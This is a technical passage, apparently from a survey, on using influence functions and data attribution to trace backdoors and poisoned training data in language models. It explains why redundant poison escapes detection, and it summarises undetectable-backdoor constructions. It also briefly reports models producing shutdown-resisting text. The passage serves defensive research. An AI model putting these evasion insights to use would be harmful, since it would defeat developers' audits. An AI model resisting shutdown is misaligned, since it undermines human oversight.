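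The crudest score is gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes this as replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. Multiplied by $-\eta$, the product approximates how much the behaviour would change if the finished model took one more training step of size $\eta$ on that example. TracIn (Garima Pruthi and colleagues, 2020) adds up these products over copies of the model saved during training. This should help with poison, because the early copies were saved before the model learned the backdoor, when the planted files still had large gradients.

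Kronecker-factored methods keep the curvature but simplify its structure. They treat each layer separately and approximate its part of the Hessian by combining two much smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. Inverting the small matrices is enough to invert the combination. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that part of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have about 34 million in total. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the directions given by the small matrices but re-estimates the curvature along each one from data.

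Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters, although they included only some of the layers and searched only a fraction of the pretraining data. One query was an assistant's refusal to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the highest-scoring passages shared only words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal. In the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a lonely computer pleads with a departing crew. If this pattern holds for poison, influence scores could find planted documents that share no wording with the output.

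Storing full gradients is a separate problem, but multiplying a gradient by a random matrix can compress it to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving its dot products with other gradients. TRAK (2023) builds a small curvature matrix from the compressed gradients. LoGra compresses the inputs and output gradients of each layer before combining them, which avoids holding a full gradient in memory. A developer can store the compressed gradients once and reuse them for every later report.

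Compressing gradients adds noise, which produces false leads in a large corpus. With 4,096 numbers per gradient, the dot product of two unrelated gradients of length 1 typically has a magnitude of around 0.016 instead of zero. Among the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo, a few would score above 0.09 by chance. TrackStar, another method of this type, scales gradients to length 1 so that a few unusually large ones don't dominate the ranking. This should make well-learned poison easier to find, since its small gradients no longer lower its score, but the score no longer estimates the effect of removing a document from training.

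Unrolling methods avoid the problem of the finished model by differentiating the training run. They use the chain rule to carry a derivative back through every training update to the weight on each example. MAGIC computes this derivative exactly. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that each MAGIC query takes about as much compute as training the model again. The developer must also be able to repeat the run with all its randomness fixed. However, one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of queries, so a developer with fifty reports of the same unsafe call could get a combined score for all fifty with the compute needed for one. SOURCE is an approximation that needs less compute. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature as constant within each.

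| Method | Treatment of curvature | What the developer must have kept | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Ignores it | Final model | One gradient per document |
| TracIn | Ignores it | Several copies from training | One gradient per document and copy |
| EK-FAC | Factors it layer by layer | Final model | Fitting the factors, then one gradient per document |
| TRAK and LoGra | Estimates it from compressed gradients | Final model | One gradient per document, reusable if stored |
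| SOURCE | Approximates it segment by segment | Several copies from training | Fitting and gradients for each segment |
| MAGIC | Follows every update exactly | A repeatable training run | About one training run per query |

MAGIC and SOURCE no longer require a convex loss or a finished optimisation, and MAGIC predicts the effect of removing random subsets of data very well. But MAGIC still estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' derivatives, and this approximation can fail badly for a large group of similar documents.

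### Exact scores that disagree

Researchers often blame approximation error when two methods rank the same documents differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that the methods may instead be estimating different quantities. In their framework, an influence score is undefined until someone has specified three things. The behaviour $B$ is the number that the score tries to explain, such as the loss on an answer or the score of one token. The intervention $P$ is what happens to the training example, which might lose its place in the data or gain a little weight. The training process $T$ turns that intervention into a new model, whether by full retraining, by one further step or by moving to a nearby optimum. The influence of example $k$ on query $q$ is then

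$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k^{\text{new}}) - B(q;\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta_k^{\text{new}}$ is the one that results from the intervention, and the average is over any randomness in training.

To separate disagreement from error, Li and colleagues used a logistic regression model that classifies pictures of clothing. The model meets the assumptions of the derivation, so they could calculate the quantities accurately instead of estimating them. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Switching the behaviour from the loss to the logit reduced $\tau$ to 0.41. The logit is the raw score the model gives the correct answer before converting scores to probabilities. Substantially increasing an example's weight instead of removing it reduced $\tau$ to 0.77, and changing the training process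 from a single step to a nearby optimum reduced it to 0.04. Gradient similarity and the classical influence function differ in this last respect, so a developer who ran both could get two unrelated lists without any bug or approximation error.

Near the finished model, the scores nevertheless share a common form,

$$-\,s_B^\top\, K\, s_\ell .$$

The training signal $s_\ell$ describes how the example's loss changes with the model's output, and the behaviour signal $s_B$ describes how the query behaviour changes with it. $K$ describes how changing the output on one input affects the output on the other under the assumed training process. A planted file can get a low score if any of the three is small. For example, the model may have learned the file so well that $s_\ell$ is close to zero, or the developer may have chosen a query behaviour that is barely sensitive to the payload.

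The second problem is easier to fix. Suppose the download function is sixty tokens long and a single token turns off the certificate check. The loss averaged over the completion gives that token one-sixtieth of the weight and mostly reflects how to write an ordinary download function, so harmless tutorials might fill the top of the list. The logit of the unsafe token, or its margin over the safe alternative, is closer to what the developer wants to explain. Li and colleagues' own backdoor test supports choosing the behaviour this carefully. But if one measure always rises when another does, as with a token's probability and its log-probability, the two give identical exact rankings.

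### Why 250 small scores can hide a large effect

Suppose that a model has one adjustable weight, $w$, attached to the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model produces the payload with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. Each of 250 identical poisoned documents contributes a loss of $\log(1+e^{-w})$, which falls as the payload becomes more likely. A penalty of $w^2/2$ pulls the weight back towards zero, and the clean documents never contain the trigger. Training therefore minimises

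$$250\log(1+e^{-w}) + \frac{w^2}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = 250(1-p)$, and the solution is $w\approx4.10$ with $p\approx0.984$. The backdoor works almost every time.

The influence of one document follows from the formula. Its training gradient is $-(1-p)\approx-0.0164$. The second derivative of the whole objective is $250\,p(1-p)+1\approx5.03$, and the payload probability changes at a rate of $p(1-p)\approx0.0161$ as $w$ changes. Since this objective is a sum and not an average, the factor of $1/n$ drops out, and removing one document should lower the probability by

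$$\frac{0.0161\times0.0164}{5.03}\approx0.00005.$$

That prediction is right for a single document. For all 250, the scores add up to a predicted drop of about 0.013. But removing all 250 leaves only the penalty, so $w$ returns to zero and the probability falls from 0.984 to 0.5. That drop of 0.484 is about 37 times the prediction.

The underestimate has two causes. First, the data contains 250 copies of the same lesson, so removing one barely changes $w$ while the other 249 remain. This accounts for a factor of about 5, since the scores predict that $w$ will fall by 0.81 when it actually falls by 4.10. Second, the S-shaped curve that turns $w$ into a probability is almost flat near 0.984 and much steeper near 0.5, which accounts for the rest. Measuring the logit instead of the probability would avoid the second cause but not the first.

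A successful attack can therefore produce lower scores than a feeble one. The same calculation for smaller numbers of poisoned documents gives these results:

| Poisoned documents | Payload probability | Predicted drop from removing one | Sum of the predictions | Real drop from removing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.099 |
| 25 | 0.908 | 0.0025 | 0.062 | 0.408 |
| 250 | 0.984 | 0.00005 | 0.013 | 0.484 |

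This is why an absolute threshold fails. A developer who flagged every document with a predicted effect above 0.001 would catch the lone document, which barely matters, and miss all 250 that make up the working backdoor. A threshold low enough to catch them could also flag many clean documents in a real corpus. An incomplete clean-up fails too. If the developer deleted 225 of the 250 documents, the payload probability with the remaining 25 would still be 0.908, as the table shows.

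A ranking may still work, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In this example the clean documents have no effect on $w$ and score exactly zero, so the 250 poisoned documents tie for first despite their tiny scores. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) also found that, for logistic regression models on real datasets, the summed scores of coherent groups usually fell well short of the groups' actual effects but put the groups in nearly the right order.

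Koh and colleagues also show that the order need not be right. For $m$ identical copies of one example, they derive a correction based on a Newton step, which recalculates the curvature after the group has gone. In the notation used here, it is

$$\text{corrected effect on } w = \frac{\text{summed influence on } w}{1 - m\,p(1-p)/H}.$$

With $m=250$ and $H=5.03$, the denominator is about 0.199, and the correction turns the predicted fall of 0.81 into the true 4.10. The correction is exact here only because the remaining objective is a parabola. The denominator varies from group to group and is smallest when few other examples support the same lesson.

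Suppose the triggered prompt also contains three unrelated features, each found in a single clean document that happens to favour the payload. If the model treats each feature as it treats the trigger and adds up their weights, the three clean documents have a predicted combined effect of 0.97 on the logit, compared with 0.81 for the poison. The real effects are 1.20 for the clean documents and 4.10 for the poison. Based on the summed scores, the developer would blame the clean documents. Ranking documents individually would be even worse, because each of the three clean documents scores about 100 times as high as a poisoned one.

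The developer needs a candidate group of documents to apply the correction, because it requires recalculating the curvature without that group. The developer could group documents by source or gradient similarity and test each group. None of the shortcuts in the previous table solves this problem. Even MAGIC, which computes the derivative exactly, would give each of the 250 documents the same tiny score if the training run had converged.

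Estimates based on real retraining can run into the same redundancy. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, 2023) trained 100,000 image classifiers on random halves of a poisoned dataset to see how the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned images. When 5% of the images were poisoned, every half contained so many poisoned images that a few more or fewer made no difference, and the resulting score had an AUROC of only 0.61. With random subsets containing 30% of the dataset instead, the number of poisoned images did matter, and the AUROC rose to 0.99.

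### What no detector can know from the data alone

The same paper argues that backdoors have no distinctive property that would let a method recognise them in any dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and kept the correct labels. The trained classifier then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. The poisoned pictures were fairly realistic, and a cat in a hat could easily occur in honest data. ImageNet also has backdoors that nobody planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make a classifier label it "tennis ball".

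A defender who has only the data therefore can't tell a trigger from an ordinary feature that the model has learned to rely on. This argument rests on examples and doesn't prove the claim for every possible dataset, but it explains why all defences rely on some assumption. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network. Others assume that the trigger is small or that the poison lowers accuracy on clean data. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

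Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as the change in the model's output, on examples with that feature, when the training set includes one more example of it. If $g(k)$ is the average output with $k$ such examples in the training set, the strength is

$$s(k) = g(k+1)-g(k).$$

They reason that an effective backdoor must be strong for some $k$, because the model fails on triggered inputs without the poison and succeeds with it. They also assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, since an attacker could use any stronger natural feature instead. If this holds, and the effects of training examples approximately add up, they prove that the poisoned examples are the solution to an optimisation problem. Solving it exactly is impractical, but their approximate version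 removed most of the effect of all eight attacks they tried. The approach would take far too much computation for a large language model, since it requires tens of thousands of training runs. It also looks only for the strongest feature, and a language model may have learned many natural associations that are stronger than an attacker's rare phrase.

The argument still allows tracing after a report. A user who reports the unsafe download call tells the developer that the behaviour is unwanted, which the data does not show. The developer can then look for the documents that caused it without proving that they are unnatural. Records of who supplied each file, and when, can add evidence. But the argument means that a high influence score cannot show intent, because a careless tutorial and a planted file can teach the model the same behaviour in the same way.

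A stronger result comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model, but it can secretly get any application approved by changing a few minor digits. In one construction, the company adds a hidden check that approves any application containing a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This holds if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an assumption that nearly all of modern cryptography depends on.

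This version hides the backdoor from someone who can only query the model, but an inspector who read the model's internals might notice the signature check. A second construction withstands full inspection of the model's weights and training data. The company uses the prescribed algorithm and honest data but tampers with the random numbers that set the model's first layer. Telling the result from a clean model would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The proof covers a simple kind of network whose first layer stays random, and a related construction covers another network with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the repeated updates used to train most neural networks.

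Having the training data does not help the bank in either case, because the data contains no poison to trace. A developer who traces an output to data therefore has to know that nobody tampered with the training process. Training the model in-house, with trustworthy code and random numbers, rules out the attacker these proofs assume.

The proofs do not show that an attacker who controls only some of the documents can achieve the same secrecy. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoned data would usually leave detectable traces, citing defences that look for unusual patterns in a network's internal activity. This is weak reassurance because Khaddaj and colleagues point to attacks designed to leave no such pattern. The secrecy guarantee also applies only to people who have not seen the backdoor in use. In the second construction, the company activates the backdoor by adding the same secret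 change to every input, so anyone with one altered application and its original could recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

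## How accurate attribution is when checked by retraining

The most direct way to find out how much these weaknesses matter in practice is to retrain. Researchers remove some of the training data, train the model again, and compare the actual change in behaviour with the change that the influence scores predicted. Removing one document at a time makes a poor test, because training is partly random and two runs on the same data can differ by more than a single document's effect. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested single removals with a training set of only 1,024 examples and repeated the comparison with 50 random seeds, but the correlation between predicted and measured effects was still only about 0.40. Most tests therefore remove many documents at once.

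### The linear datamodeling score

The usual test starts with one behaviour, such as the log-probability that a code assistant writes the unsafe download call. Researchers draw a few hundred random subsets of the training data, train a model on each and record the behaviour. Their prediction for a subset is the sum of its documents' influence scores. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results:

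$$\text{LDS} = \text{Spearman}_b\Big(\sum_{i\in S_b} a_i,\; f(\theta_{S_b})\Big).$$

Here $S_b$ is subset number $b$, $a_i$ is the score of document $i$, $\theta_{S_b}$ is the model trained on $S_b$, and $f$ is the behaviour. The LDS is 1 if the two orders agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Papers usually report the average LDS over many queries.

Suppose a developer trains five models on different subsets. Model A turns out to be the most likely to write the unsafe call and model E the least likely. Two influence methods predict the order like this:

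| Model | Actual rank | Rank predicted by a method with LDS 0.5 | Rank predicted by a method with LDS 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |

With five models, the correlation is $1-\sum d^2/20$, where $d$ is the gap between a model's predicted and actual ranks. The squared gaps add up to 10 for the first method and 18 for the second, giving correlations of 0.5 and 0.1. The first method at least separates the three likelier models from the other two, while the second puts the worst model near the bottom. With hundreds of models and roughly bell-shaped scores, a method with an LDS of 0.5 correctly picks the likelier of two models about 67% of the time. With an LDS of 0.1, it does so about 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

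An investigator cares more about the top of the document ranking, which the LDS does not measure. A method could rank all twenty planted files first and still have a low LDS because it misjudged thousands of small contributions from clean files. Random subsets are also a weak test when a backdoor is redundant. In the earlier example with 250 identical poisoned documents, a random half of the data would typically contain between 117 and 133 of them, and the payload probability would stay between 0.970 and 0.973, a difference that the randomness of training could easily hide.

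### What current methods score

Li and colleagues compared several methods using GPT2-small (124 million parameters) and about 233,000 passages of Wikipedia text. Their method, LoRIF, starts from compressed gradients, as LoGra does, but stores each layer's gradient as the product of two thin matrices. This takes much less space, so the developer can compress the gradient less beforehand.

| Method | LDS | Stored data | Time for 487 queries |
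|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 3 seconds |
| Gradient similarity | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

EK-FAC is the most accurate method, but it recomputes every training gradient for each batch of queries. The other methods compute the gradients once and store them.

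Scores were lower in a test on larger models. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters on 2.7 billion to 18.2 billion tokens, and used 256 subsets at each size. Their method learns small adjustments to the model's internal activity that each imitate the effect of training on one subset, without using parameter gradients. It then looks for the few documents that best explain all the subsets' effects. STRIDE's LDS was 0.158 to 0.179, compared with 0.113 to 0.127 for LoGra and 0.084 to 0.095 for simple keyword matching. At the largest size, STRIDE took 9.9 hours, compared with an estimated 52 for LoGra. A method with an LDS of 0.17 correctly predicts which of two models is more likely to produce an output only about 56% of the time.

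At that level of accuracy, a single top-ranked document is weak evidence. Dagli and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", and the model continued defiantly. STRIDE traced this output to advice for federal contractors on preparing for a US government shutdown. The document may have contributed, but the shared word "shutdown" explains its rank at least as well.

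Adding up separate scores is itself a source of error, according to Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*. Their method scores a whole group and includes a penalty for documents that push the model in the same direction. In idealised form, the predicted value of a training set $S$ is

$$\hat U(S)=\sum_{i\in S}a_i-\lambda\Big\lVert\sum_{i\in S}u_i\Big\rVert^2,$$

where $u_i$ is the parameter change that document $i$ causes and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the set contains $m$ identical documents, it follows that removing all of them has an effect $\lambda m(m-1)\lVert u\rVert^2$ larger than the sum of $m$ separate removals. This is the kind of correction that the 250 documents need.

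GRASP reached an average LDS of 0.361 on five benchmarks, against 0.174 for TracIn, 0.118 for TRAK and 0.051 for BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. It also kept its lead when the team repeated one benchmark's retraining with three random seeds. However, the model had only 50 million parameters, and the behaviour was its loss on benchmark questions, which is much broader than a single suspect output. Because papers differ in such choices, their LDS figures aren't directly comparable. Someone also has to propose the groups, but GRASP can score 100,000 of them in about five seconds once it has processed the data.

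### Removing a property and looking for its source

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested the document ranking more directly by choosing a behaviour whose source was known. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a certain property. They kept the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the first had presumably learned to answer those from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each query had the property.

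Four of the properties were grammatical. One set of sentences, for example, contained reflexive pronouns, and the matching queries tested whether the model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". The other properties were facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For that fact, the team removed the sentences that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only the rarer name. The team trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and a separate one on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

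The team compared BM25 with three influence methods: gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (EK-FAC without the final re-estimation of curvature). The table gives the best result from any of the three on the largest training sets.

| Property | Top ten sentences with the property | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | up to 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | up to 51% | About equal |
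| Words that need a negative ("not playing anymore") | up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | Perfect, at 100% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

Of the three, K-FAC was the best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25 got a perfect result because the right and wrong sentences differ only in the pronoun, and a keyword search for that difference finds sentences with the same pronoun. Keyword search would probably also make it easy to find a payload with equally distinctive wording.

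Many of the wrongly ranked sentences were still related to the query. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself" even though it has no reflexive pronoun. For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name great weight in a very short sentence. Other sentences used the right phrase, such as "capital of", but were about a different place or contained neither name.

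To get these figures, the team scored each sentence by its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one, a comparison that an investigator might not think to make. Using only the influence on the correct version was not enough for the reflexive pronouns and the negative expressions. For the download function, the developer can make this comparison by writing a safe version of the code and ranking files by their influence on the unsafe version minus their influence on the safe one.

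It can also be hard to remove something a model has learned. Removing the supporting sentences reduced accuracy on the facts that the corpus covered from 18.8% to 15.1% on the openly licensed text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. The model often guessed correctly from other associations. Only 52 facts in the openly licensed text and 261 in Wikipedia were learned with the supporting sentences but not without them.

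In some respects the search was easier than a real one. The influence methods ranked a sample of five million sentences that included all the sentences supporting each fact but left out most of the unrelated ones. However, the models were small, and larger ones may give more sensible rankings. The team also trained each model with only one random seed.

### Influence on an output and support for it

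*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used TrackStar to show that the documents that support an output, by stating or implying the same thing, are often not the ones that influenced it most. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million web passages and looked for the sources of 5,415 facts. BM25 put a supporting passage in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

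The researchers then gave the finished model one more training step on each top-ranked passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's by 0.83. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, sentences known to state the fact raised the probability less than the sentences TrackStar ranked highest. This measure probably favours gradient methods, because one extra step on the finished model is close to what gradient similarity calculates. It also doesn't show that the model originally learned the answer from that passage. If a backdoor already works 98% of the time, another step on a planted file could hardly raise the payload's probability.

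Some of TrackStar's non-supporting passages made sense, such as one about an Amsterdam orchestra that ranked first when the model said that the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from Germany. Others looked like noise, such as a gaming podcast that ranked first for Cadillac being founded in Detroit. Long, repetitive pages also ranked high, perhaps because many slightly relevant sentences add up to a high score. The overlap between influence and support grew with larger models and longer training but remained far from complete.

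Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap with EK-FAC. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents for two Cohere models. For factual questions, a document containing the answer appeared in the top 500 for 55% of the 7-billion-parameter model's questions and 30% of the 35-billion-parameter model's. Not all the misses are errors by the influence method, because the larger model had more obscure questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened, and the sample may not have contained every answer. For arithmetic and algebra, the answer appeared in the top 500 for only 7.4% of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger one's. The top documents instead showed how to do that kind of calculation, often in code.

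A poisoned document can also influence an output without supporting it, like the number lists that taught a model to answer in German. The innocent tutorials that contain the unsafe call support the output without influencing it. Judging by its score, the same seems true of a planted file that states the payload outright but has 249 copies.

Dagli and colleagues show how a matching method can mislead. They added copies of maths problems to a model's fine-tuning data and then searched for the copies. AirRep, which compares learned representations of the text, found 89.8% of the copies of problems the model had memorised and 94.2% of the copies of problems it had not. It was good at finding identical text, but its success did not show whether training on that text had changed the model.

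Keyword search loses its advantage when the wording doesn't match. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced names in the training evidence with similar but incorrect ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the model would learn a consistent falsehood. On Llama-3.1-8B, the keyword search method BM25 placed 31% of the relevant documents in its top 50, compared with 63% for gradient similarity with gradients scaled to equal length. A much simpler comparison of the model's internal activity did equally well. Across the benchmark, no attribution method was best on every task, and methods that need little compute often matched those that need much more.

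### Deleting what the scores point to

For a developer, an attribution method is useful if deleting the documents it ranks highest and retraining improves the model. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 harmless examples with fewer than 100 unsafe ones hidden among them. A random ranking would have an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of at most about 0.01. On Llama-3.1-8B, a gradient-based method called LESS reached 0.627. In a retraining test, removing the 30 examples LESS ranked highest made models safer.

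But when the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, LESS's AUPRC fell to 0.372 because it misidentified the refusals as unsafe examples, which they resemble. WildGuard, which classifies the text directly, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. Backdoors can pose a similar problem, since an attacker may plant clean counterparts next to the poison, as with the safe download functions that lack the triggering comment. A classifier trained to recognise toxic text wouldn't necessarily help with those.

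Deletion can also fail because whole documents are too coarse a unit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a team led by Zachary Coalson used EK-FAC to trace toxic output from a small model trained on a billion tokens. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words or from isolated odd words in harmless text. When the team instead discouraged the model from learning particular tokens, about 2% of the total, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

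The same could happen with a planted line in a long source file, where the rest of the file may dominate the file's score. Grosse and colleagues show how to divide a document's score among its tokens, which could at least help an investigator find the suspicious line. They caution that the division is imprecise because a token's contribution also reflects the text around it.

### From millions of examples to trillions of tokens

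So far, the studies with the largest searches have not used the strictest checks. Testing by LDS requires hundreds of training runs, which is impractical for large models, so researchers use weaker checks on them.

| Study | Largest model | Data searched | Main check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | Part of the pretraining data, or 10,000 filtered passages per query | Agreement with the Bregman response |
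| Ruis and colleagues | 35 billion | 5 million documents, 2.5 billion tokens | Removing top-ranked fine-tuning data from a smaller model |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | 365 million passages, 160 billion tokens | One extra training step |
| Li and colleagues (LoRIF) | 70 billion | Up to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | One extra training step; LDS for GPT2-small |
| Dagli and colleagues (STRIDE) | 32 billion | Pretraining data of up to 18.2 billion tokens in the LDS test | LDS for models of up to 1.38 billion parameters; only selected examples for larger ones |
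| Min and colleagues (GRASP) | 50 million | A pool of 10 billion tokens | LDS |

Computing the training gradients is the main obstacle. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues estimated that searching an entire pretraining corpus for one query would take as much computation as pretraining itself, which then cost millions of dollars. They instead compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, and compared each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. Ruis and colleagues used this method to process about 80 questions together. It suits a developer who has many reports to trace at once, but a report that arrives later requires another pass through the data.

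TrackStar and LoRIF avoid that by storing compressed training gradients. TrackStar's index for 365 million passages is 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, an index for OLMo-2-32B's 3.2 billion training documents would be about 760 terabytes. Computing the gradients would take over 100 times as much computation because both the model and the corpus are larger.

LoRIF's best index for the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus-70B takes up 1.3 terabytes and answers 1,000 queries in about 14 minutes. In the test with one extra training step, its top-ranked examples raised the output's probability by 0.39 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for LoGra's. The index covers 3.8 million examples, and OLMo's corpus has about 840 times as many documents. If storage and time grew in proportion, an index of that corpus would exceed a petabyte, and 1,000 queries would take about eight days on the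 same hardware. Li and colleagues have not yet tested LoRIF on a full pretraining corpus.

Fine-tuning data is much easier to index. An index of several million examples is already practical, so a code assistant's 80,000 files would be a small job. Indexing them doesn't guarantee that the planted files would rank first, however. Accuracy also depends on the number of candidates, so a small test can be very misleading. Chang and colleagues measured TRAK's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a supporting sentence always comes first. TRAK scored 0.401 when choosing from about 300 sentences per fact, but only 0.001 when choosing from 19.6 million. They attribute much of this drop to flaws in how TRAK computes and scales its gradients, which had not been obvious with 300 candidates.

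### What a candidate filter would discard

A developer can close the gap in scale by using a cheap method to pick candidates and computing influence scores only for those. Grosse and colleagues used a form of TF-IDF, which gives each word in the query a weight according to its rarity:

$$\text{weight}(t)=\log\left(\frac{C-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}+1\right).$$

Here $C$ is the number of documents in the corpus and $n_t$ is the number that contain word $t$. A document's score is roughly the sum of the weights of the words it shares with the query. They kept the top 10,000 documents. That would be about three in every million documents in OLMo's corpus.

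A rare trigger would get through easily. In OLMo's corpus, a made-up word found only in 250 planted documents would have a weight of about 16.4, while a word found in a tenth of all documents would have a weight of 2.3. Sharing the trigger would therefore count as much as sharing seven common words. As with a text search for the trigger, this works only if the report includes the user's prompt.

The filter is more likely to discard poison without distinctive wording. It ranks the twenty files with the unsafe download call against every clean file that downloads something. If more than 10,000 of those clean files resemble the query more closely, the filter drops the planted files before their influence is scored. It would almost certainly discard the number lists that led to the German answers and the terse software answers that led to a fondness for the United Kingdom. It would also discard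 insecure code when the reported output is a remark about enslaving humans. Influence scores could add the most to a text search in these cases. Grosse and colleagues warn more generally that filtering by shared words hides the more abstract patterns of influence.

Random sampling, which Ruis and colleagues used, has no such bias but misses rare documents. If a developer drew 5 million of OLMo's 3.2 billion documents at random, the sample would contain on average 0.4 of the 250 poisoned ones. The chance that it contained none would be about two in three, and the influence method would still return a ranked list.

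## Tests with planted poison in fine-tuning data

A fine-tuning dataset is small enough for a developer to score every example, without first using a candidate filter that might discard the poison. Researchers can also test tracing more directly. They mix poisoned examples into clean data, train a model, and check whether an attribution method ranks the planted examples first when given the model's bad output. Because they know which examples are poisoned, they can calculate precision, recall and AUPRC from a single trained model, whereas the LDS requires hundreds.

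A high score in such a test doesn't prove that the method measured influence. If every poisoned example contains the same odd word, a method that only detects the word will score just as well. Some studies therefore also delete the top-ranked examples and retrain the model to see whether the bad behaviour goes away.

### Investigating an attack that has already worked

The approach comes from security research. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, argue that attackers routinely break new defences soon after their release, so defenders also need a way to trace a successful attack to its cause. They group the training data into clusters and repeatedly prune the ones that appear innocent, until only the suspected poison remains. They report over 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall across all the attacks they tried, and the tool withstood four countermeasures designed to defeat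 it. Working with clusters should also help with redundant poison. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, extended poison forensics to models that many parties train jointly on their own data.

Tracing starts from a bad output, but a defender may not know which outputs the attacker targeted. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) try to find the target by looking for predictions that depend on a group of unusually influential training examples. They note that knowing the target also helps investigators reason about who the attacker is.

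Hammoudeh and Lowd had to correct what they call the low-loss penalty to find such groups. Well-learned poison gets a low score because its gradients are small. Renormalized influence removes the size of the training gradient from the score, so a well-learned example can still rank high if its gradient points in the right direction. They found that this improved influence estimates, often by a factor of ten or more.

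### Scores before and after a change to the input

Correcting for low loss doesn't solve the opposite problem, that many clean examples also have high scores. In *Delta-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, each with 50,000 training images, and gave every tracing method one misclassified test image. They used three attacks. BadNet adds a small patch to a corner of the image and changes its label. The frequency trigger spreads a nearly invisible pattern over the whole image and also changes the label. Witches' Brew adds an invisible pattern but keeps the correct label, so someone who inspects a poisoned image sees nothing wrong.

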